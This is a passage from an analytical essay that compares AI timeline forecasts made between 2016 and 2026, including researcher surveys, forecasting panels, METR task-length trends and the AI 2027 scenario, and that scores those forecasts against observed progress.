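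Cotra had come to agree with much of this, but expected more difficulties. Models were still poor at learning unfamiliar skills from a few examples, and they failed on strange or hostile inputs. She thought developers could work around both problems with larger models and a lot of tedious engineering. How soon they did so mattered because spending on training could grow very quickly for only a few more years, after which further growth would depend on building new chip factories and data centres. She gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace remote workers before that slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

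They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Cotra and Erdil thought that unexpected problems should stretch a forecast in proportion to its length, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extrapolate a trend, such as the one in chip prices. This is nearly the reverse of the reasoning behind the ten-step estimate, in which each additional requirement makes success less likely. His argument is sound for the trend in computing power, but getting from more computing power to a machine that can do a whole job still involves steps that nobody has extrapolated.

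Erdil disagreed on a more basic point, whether models based on compute captured most of what mattered. He gave that a 50% chance, and said that if he fully accepted the models, he would end up roughly where Cotra was. If they were wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it to take much longer. He gave a one in three chance that AGI was more than 75 years away. He also distrusted arguments with very dramatic conclusions, and his own ability to find the flaws in them. But he put little weight on the market's apparent lack of concern, because he thought it was hard to know what prices would look like if investors expected AGI soon.

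His median makes him sound more sceptical about 2036 than he was. Even half of Cotra's 50% by that year is 25%, and a constant yearly chance with a median 40 years away gives 20%. The most cautious of the three therefore seems to have given AI that can do remote work about twice the probability that Karnofsky gave transformative AI in his 2016 estimate.

Around the end of 2024 they returned to the subject in the comments. Cotra's timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. She described her new timelines as slightly longer than those of another commenter, whose timelines were about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's, which works out at a median of about 2031. But she had again overestimated how useful AI would be to people who don't program. She had expected a reliable agent that could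 book flights and do the shopping before AI could handle hour-long programming tasks.

Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027 and later led work on the scenario *AI 2027*. Performance on the tests he cared about had risen faster than he expected, while large new models had appeared more slowly. During the discussion he had also sketched, as a thought experiment, a sequence of developments that began in early 2024 and ran about a year ahead of his real forecast. In a later comment he judged that the world had reached roughly the fourth stage, some months later than in the sketch.

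In 2023, Erdil described a median scenario in which AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and individual AI companies might earn about $30 billion a year within ten, without transforming the economy. He later acknowledged that AI's mathematical ability and revenue had grown two or three times as fast as he expected. He apparently moved his median date forward only to 2055, because he saw no similar acceleration in AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently over long periods.

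Erdil and Kokotajlo had also found a test that would change one of their minds. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't program, wanted AI assistants that could build most of his machine learning experiments while he designed them and interpreted the results. He thought he would probably have such assistants within four years, while Erdil thought he probably wouldn't have them within fifteen. The four years end in late 2027, and the coding agents of 2026 already do much of this work.

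## 2016 to 2026: what surveys and forecasting panels said, and how they scored

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had hours to question one another. Most published forecasts come from larger groups who answer a fixed question, sometimes in a few minutes. Their answers contain less reasoning, but an organiser can ask a new sample the same question every few years and see how opinion changes.

### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

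AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times with almost identical questions. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round. Respondents answered the survey in December 2024, but the results did not come out until September 2026.

| Asked in | Respondents | Median date, HLMI | Median date, full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
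| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues give the dates up to 2023, and Portfolio (2026) gives those for 2024. For HLMI in the 2022 round, Portfolio gives 2059, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues do. Grace and colleagues also describe their date as 37 years after the survey, so the difference is probably rounding. Their date for full automation, 2136, is two years earlier than the one in the original 2016 results.

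The median HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, thirteen years earlier in the next fifteen months, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after that. ChatGPT came out between the second and third rounds. In 2023, AI Impacts also invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, but the new respondents held similar views to the old ones, so the wider sample doesn't explain the thirteen-year shift.

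The full-automation median moved even further between 2022 and 2023, by 48 years, but other answers changed much less. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI went from 2029 to 2027. Respondents also dated 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and these moved only one year earlier on average. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, 15 had moved later by 2023, while HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. These answers are hard to fit into one consistent picture of progress.

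People who reply may also differ from those who don't. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach, pays respondents, and keeps the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk have no special reason to take part. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024 (2,052 of 19,874 people). AI Impacts then removed the 2024 respondents it had invited by mistake.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others but were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to reply, which makes the survey's dates slightly too late. Portfolio mentions that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less. If these staff expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the true median for the field is earlier still. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates and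 sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

### Every task or every occupation

The strongest reason for doubt is the gap in the last column. The two questions are nearly equivalent, yet their medians have always been at least 56 years apart. Different people answered each question, so no respondent had to reconcile the two answers. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers expected to have AI that does everything better than people and then hold it back for several generations, even while it did AI research.

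Respondents' own experience gives a third estimate. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what share of the progress needed for human-level performance their area had made since they started working in it. At the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years that researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far below the 93 they gave for full automation.

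People who think about "every task" may picture ordinary work and not the hard cases that the other group had just considered. If so, the HLMI date would be too early as an answer to the literal question. It might still be the better guide to transformative AI, which doesn't require machines to do the hardest jobs.

The effect of wording is about three times as large as the total change in the HLMI median since 2016. The dates in these forecasts are therefore much less trustworthy than the direction in which they have moved. AI Impacts kept the wording nearly constant between surveys, and both medians have moved earlier since 2022.

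### The superforecasters of 2022

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 80 superforecasters, who had proven records in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI and other dangers. The participants worked in teams for four months and wrote out their reasons. The organisers could not wait until 2060 to award prizes for long-range questions, so for these they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say.

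Rose Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, sets out the results. One question asked when a single AI system would do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a person;
- answer questions well across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less.

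The superforecasters' median was 2060, and they gave it a 5% chance of happening by 2035. The experts' median was 2046. Both groups also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed. The superforecasters' estimates were 1% by 2030 and about 21% by 2050, and the experts' were 3% and 46%.

A questionnaire after the tournament produced much lower figures. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or would transform the world as profoundly. They gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. But they gave only a 3% chance of such growth from any cause by 2100. An event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so some of them must have contradicted themselves. The experts' answers were even less consistent, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.

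Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about a year, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to technology decades away. They also stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records of their own, estimated a 31% chance that by 2030 a system could pass a hard Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. The two groups answered different questions, but such a large difference between their estimates suggests that skilled forecasters can disagree about AI as much as anyone else.

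### The LEAP panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked panelists about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses an unusually demanding definition. A commercially available system must outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by 2025 performance and across all sectors. It must do so "on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform", at "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

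Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

People will probably quote these results as "AGI by 2050", which leaves out the other 20%. Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the odds become even only around 2058. (This is approximate, since the median of one answer times the median of another need not match what any one panelist believes.)

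The question is also about the panel's future opinion. If a system meets the definition in 2036 and the experts argue about it for three years, the correct answer is 2039. The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with this kind of wording in an earlier round, when it asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average expert answered 23%, which could mean certainty that 23% of the panel would say so or a 23% chance that everyone would. According to its *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute first reported the figure as a plain probability and corrected this after criticism.

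Another question from the spring is closer to Karnofsky's rough definition. Panelists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave 35% to level 8 and 35% to levels 9 and 10 together. Superforecasters gave 34% and about 32%. Both groups think AI is more likely to reach level 9 or 10 by 2040 than to meet the Institute's definition of AGI. These forecasts are consistent if AI can transform the world without beating the best tenth of professionals in every office job.

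### Metaculus and a small poll

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast. In a July 2025 copy of its question *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), the median forecast from 155 forecasters was June 2037. They gave a 25% chance by August 2029, a 75% chance by May 2059, and an 11% chance that it would come after 2100. On a related question, the median date for world output to exceed its previous peak by 30% was October 2050. Metaculus users therefore seem to expect transformative AI well before growth of that kind, as in Muehlhauser's comparison with 1810.

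Some XPT participants discounted Metaculus because they thought its users were too optimistic about AI. In October 2022, the site's median forecast for its stricter definition of AGI was 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that such forecasts have since moved to about 2030, even when the definition includes robotics.

A poll from October 2026 gave even earlier dates. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews asked 103 authors of AI papers when a system would match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said one already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have expected both the breakthrough and AGI by 2031, or believed both had already happened. Converting these shares into a probability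 for 2036 would require knowing how sure each person was.

### The probabilities for 2036

In the table, "percentiles" means the figure was estimated by drawing a straight line between two published points on a forecast. "Rule" means it was estimated from the constant yearly chance used earlier for median dates, which is a much rougher method. The table also includes the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

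| Forecast | Made in | Published date or probability | By 2036 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2016 | median 2061 | 20% | published |
| Zhang and colleagues, HLMI | 2019 | median 2060 | 25% | rule |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2022 | median 2060 | 19% | percentiles |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2023 | median 2047 | 28% | percentiles |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2024 | median 2042 | 37% | rule |
| AI Impacts, full automation | 2022 | median 2164 | 7% | rule |
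| AI Impacts, full automation | 2023 | 10% by 2037 | just under 10% | percentiles |
| AI Impacts, full automation | 2024 | median 2098 | 11% | rule |
| XPT superforecasters, advanced AI | 2022 | median 2060 | 7% | percentiles |
| XPT experts, advanced AI | 2022 | median 2046 | 24% | percentiles |
| XPT superforecasters, Bostrom affirms AGI | 2022 | 21% by 2050 | 7% | percentiles |
| XPT experts, Bostrom affirms AGI | 2022 | 46% by 2050 | 16% | percentiles |
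| XPT superforecasters, AGI (questionnaire) | 2022–23 | 13% by 2070 | 4% | rule |
| XPT superforecasters, 15% growth | 2022–23 | 3.8% by 2070 | 1% | rule |
| Samotsvety, hard Turing test | 2023 | 31% by 2030 | 41% | percentiles |
| Metaculus, stricter AGI | 2022 | median 2040 | 42% | rule |
| Metaculus, transformative AI | 2025 | median June 2037 | 48% | percentiles |
| LEAP experts, AGI | 2026 | 20% by 2039 | 15% | percentiles |
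| LEAP superforecasters, AGI | 2026 | 80% × median 2047 | 22% | rule |
| LEAP experts, AI ranks with agriculture | 2026 | 35% by 2040 | 26% | rule |
| LEAP superforecasters, AI ranks with agriculture | 2026 | 32% by 2040 | 24% | rule |

The LEAP experts' 15% is based on the assumption that the chance rises evenly from zero in 2026. Applying the rule to their median gives 20%, so the superforecasters' 22% is probably also a few points too high.

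Some panels gave probabilities below Karnofsky's 10%. The superforecasters of 2022 did so on every version of the question, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed did so for full automation in 2022 and, narrowly, in 2023. Anyone who trusted those groups most had good reason at the time to think his estimate too high. But all the forecasts below 10% date from 2022 or 2023, and most of them concern something harder than transformative AI. Every forecast from 2024 onwards is above 10%, although the 11% for full automation is too rough to be clearly higher.

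### How the forecasters scored

None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can score the forecasts yet, but the same groups also made short-range predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared many of those predictions with what happened. Todd co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and is a LEAP panelist, so he was partly scoring his own forecasts.

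| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd, above most panelists: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | LEAP experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
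| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most panelists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. In September 2026 an OpenAI model appears to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm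 the proof, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while experts had underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, which many people had thought extreme, was among the more accurate forecasts.

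The Institute reached a similar verdict on its own panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its earlier work had found the same error on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The result on programming is less dramatic than it looks, however. As a reader of the Institute's post pointed out, the hard set had only 15 problems. The best models had each solved one, though not the same one, and between them they had solved three. The new model solved five, two of which no other model had managed. (Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps because the problems change from quarter to quarter.)

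Todd blames his errors on two things. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, but test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will be far too low once the curve steepens.

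### Why the dates may not be wrong by as much

In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take more than five years to reach 97%. They reached 94% in thirteen months, about five times as fast. Dividing the LEAP experts' 24 years to AGI by five would move their date to 2031, but this assumes that whatever made the benchmark easy will also make the rest of the work toward AGI easy.

There are good reasons to doubt that. Benchmark problems can be marked, and developers can train models on similar ones. Much paid work has no correct answer to check against, and a researcher may wait months to learn whether a project was worth starting. In the table above, the forecasts of mathematics and programming scores were years too slow, the forecast of AI use at work was low by less than two percentage points, and the forecast of little effect on the wider economy was right. Revenue is a serious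 exception, because customers who spend tens of billions of dollars on AI want more than high test scores. In 2016, forecasters who predicted when AI would be able to do a wider mix of tasks were also too slow about text and coding, but too fast about robots.

The misses are also correlated. Better models raise scores in mathematics, programming and long software tasks together, so a forecaster who misjudged the pace of language models once will be wrong on all of them. Todd's review also covers only 18 months. People who forecast late dates often expect the last part to be the hardest. Several XPT teams argued that skills might not generalise to new situations, that training data might run out, or that returns would diminish near the end. Faster early progress doesn't refute the arguments about generalisation or diminishing returns, but it does count against anyone who expected progress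 to have slowed by now.

The misses should move a forecast for 2036 only to the extent that such fast progress was more likely if transformative AI is close. Suppose a panelist gave transformative AI by 2036 a 15% probability. If such fast progress was twice as likely in a world that gets it by then as in one that doesn't, the odds rise from 15:85 to 30:85, a probability of 26%. If it was only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to 17%. People who think today's methods are nearly sufficient will choose a higher ratio than those who think an important invention is missing, and scores on existing benchmarks can't be used to determine who is right.

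The LEAP panelists have changed their answers only slightly. The Institute compared the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave on Silver's scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, after several of the benchmark surprises. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, although they had been the slower group in Todd's review.

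## 2024 to 2026: extrapolating computing power and task length

Since 2025, many forecasters have relied heavily on one trend, the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can finish on their own. Most test scores are of little use over long periods because they stop at 100%, but task length has no upper limit, so forecasters can extend the trend to tasks that take a month or a year of work. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do unaided. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

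### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or an expert's estimate if there are no reliable timings. A model then attempts every task six times (about eight in earlier rounds, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*). METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

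P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h* the formula gives 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at *h* × 4^(−1/*b*).

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

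| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
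| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | roughly 16 hours | too uncertain to use |

The first five rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks. These rows predate METR's March 2026 correction to its curve fitting. The row for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the Mythos figure comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

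The intervals widen because METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails, and the newest models fail very few. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Some lower values are also uncertain, because people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more. “When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it,” David Rein of METR wrote about the Opus 4.6 result.

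### From sixteen hours to a year

How fast the horizon is growing depends on which models the forecaster includes.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old task set | Doubling time, new task set | Growth per year, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

For 2019, the new set includes old estimates for the earliest models. Part of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. With the new set, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by more than a third. This makes the trend line steeper, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new set is better but accepts that it measures something slightly different.

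The extrapolation multiplies the number of doublings between the current horizon and the target by the doubling time. It counts a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000. It starts in April 2026, when Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and, according to Todd, AI reached an 80% horizon of three hours. At the 50% standard, a year-long task is log₂(2,000/16), or about seven, doublings away.

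| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| One month, 80% success | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| One year, 50% success | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| One year, 80% success | June 2029 | October 2031 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds about 2.4 doublings, which take ten months at the fast rate and seventeen at the slow one. Measurement error matters even more, because the interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at the fast rate and 26 at the slow one.

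Still, every date in the table falls before 2036, most of them well before. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, people who expect later dates should revise their assumptions. On these trends, AI would reach that point before the end of the decade. A sceptic about 2036 has to argue that the trend will slow, or that an AI able to finish a year-long benchmark task could still be far from able to transform the world.

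### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depicts AI taking over all programming at an AI company around the start of 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. It described what they considered the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median. Their group, the AI Futures Project, later replaced the forecasting method behind it with the AI Futures Model, a simulation that anyone can run with their own numbers. Roughly speaking, getting from task lengths to a date takes four decisions:

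1. how long a task AI has to complete, at 80% reliability, before it can replace human programmers;
2. how fast the horizon is doubling now;
3. whether later doublings will take more or less time than present ones;
4. how much AI will speed up its own development, and how much slower growth in compute and staff will hold it back.

The third decision caused the most argument about the original scenario. The curve in *AI 2027* was faster than exponential, so each doubling took less time than the one before. One reason to expect this is that someone who can manage a six-month project probably needs few new skills to manage a year-long one. If, for example, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon at 80% success reaches a year in May 2028 instead of June 2029, and becomes infinite after 40 months. METR had tested a curve of this general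 kind on models released up to March 2025 and found that an ordinary exponential fitted much better.

A forum user, tdo (2025), posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*. A commenter called it strong evidence against the scenario, whose graph showed four hours by the end of that year, and doubted that any model would close an eightfold gap in time. He was right about 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. But Mythos Preview reached three to four hours on the revised tasks the following spring, so the graph was only about half a year too early.

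The main milestone in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) is an automated coder, which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling faster, every 4 months for Kokotajlo and every 4.5 for Lifland, instead of every 5.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one.

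Nine doublings take 13.5 months less at the faster rate. The lower requirement removes another six months, and together these account for roughly the whole shift in Kokotajlo's date. The six months depend on a judgement about what programmers' work requires, which measuring time horizons cannot settle.

In November they shortened their timelines much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put only a 50% chance on the superhuman researcher arriving before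 2029.

Their main new evidence was a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred at under 4%. They trusted the new evidence and moved their dates. But such a large miss within three months is also a reason to trust the model less about the next ten years, and they had reached no firm conclusion about what went wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

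An automated coder would not by itself meet any of Karnofsky's three descriptions of transformative AI, because a company could pass the test with AI that still couldn't choose a good research question, run a laboratory or do most of the world's jobs. Assuming a constant yearly chance, Lifland's April median of mid-2030 implies about an 80% chance of an automated coder by 2036. The probability of transformative AI by then is that figure multiplied by the chance that the remaining steps also happen in time. The AI Futures forecasters think those steps would follow within a year or two, because automated coders would speed up the research. AI that can do all white-collar work is much closer to the definition and could probably meet the science description.

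### How AI 2027 has compared with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what happened and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd reports a later range of 70% to 90%.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
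| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The forecasters compared progress on the 80% time horizon with two of their own curves and got different results. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a central run of the underlying model. The second comparison is more favorable to the method, but readers in 2025 saw the first curve.

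The scenario's year of rapid change, 2027, begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the period would run from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the AI Futures Model to allow for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the 65% period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Even if the scenario, whose dates most people called extreme, was too fast by a third, it would still place the whole transition well before 2036. But the grading covers only the early part of the scenario, and the accuracy of its revenue prediction for 2025 is weak evidence about whether superintelligence would follow a year after automated coding.

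### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Critics of the time-horizon trend mostly accept that models are improving. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus (2026) objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so horizons at higher success rates probably follow the same trend. METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure a 99% horizon.

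If the 50% and 80% horizons are growing at the same rate, requiring higher reliability delays the date, possibly by a long time, but doesn't change the slope. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours, *b* in METR's formula is about 0.83, and the same curve puts the 99% horizon below four minutes. That estimate is far outside the range where the fit is trustworthy, but it shows why a model with a 16-hour horizon can't simply take over an engineer's two-day assignments.

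Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the human sample small and biased towards METR's peers. METR has acknowledged most of the first complaint. Its tasks involve no other people, rarely penalise mistakes and have answers that a program can score, and models did worse on messier ones. METR also says its human testers were new to each task, so someone who knew the project would often need much less time. This makes the absolute lengths doubtful, but the doubling time wouldn't change if every length were exaggerated by the same factor.

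The trend also appears outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used rougher data to examine other skills, including driving and operating a computer. Time horizons for these skills also grew exponentially, but from very different starting points, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations of publicly available models in November 2026 and directly tested work that is hard to score. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's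 staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The strongest evidence against these extrapolations comes from AI companies' own data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published on how often AI succeeds at their employees' real tasks. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes long at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had expected a gap of up to about tenfold, because people who know a project work faster than newcomers.

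A gap of this size doesn't by itself delay the dates past 2036. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a year of work takes about 13 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take until early 2031, and at seven months, until spring 2034. The horizon would reach a year by the end of 2036 if it doubled at least every nine and a half months. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, the extrapolations fail. But June to October is a short period, and employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

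### Computing power and its limits

Longer task horizons have depended on rapidly growing compute, and that growth will be hard to sustain. Compute in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, according to the measurements used earlier to check Cotra's forecast. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.5 years, as she assumed, developers have to multiply their spending by about 2.7 each year to maintain that pace. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2026, the largest would cost about $55 billion in 2030, $400 billion in 2032 and, in 2034, $3 trillion, which is around a tenth of annual US output.

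Developers have also gained compute by letting each training run last longer, but a model trained for several years would be out of date before it was finished. More chips and electricity require new factories, power stations and transmission lines, which take years to build. Text is another constraint. Under the Chinchilla result, the best amount of training data grows with the square root of compute, so four more years of 3.6-fold annual growth in compute would require about 13 times as much data. People don't write good new text nearly that fast. Developers can train on model-generated text or problems with checkable answers, but those work best in fields like mathematics and programming.

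None of these limits was clearly holding back progress in late 2026. METR's investigators at Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in compute, data or methods over the next twelve months. They were not confident, because their view had changed several times as they learned more. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in February that no leading company had run a substantially larger training job than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. If they were right, task lengths kept growing without a substantially larger training run, so the gains must have come from elsewhere, such as better methods and more training on checkable problems.

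### Task length under a compute slowdown

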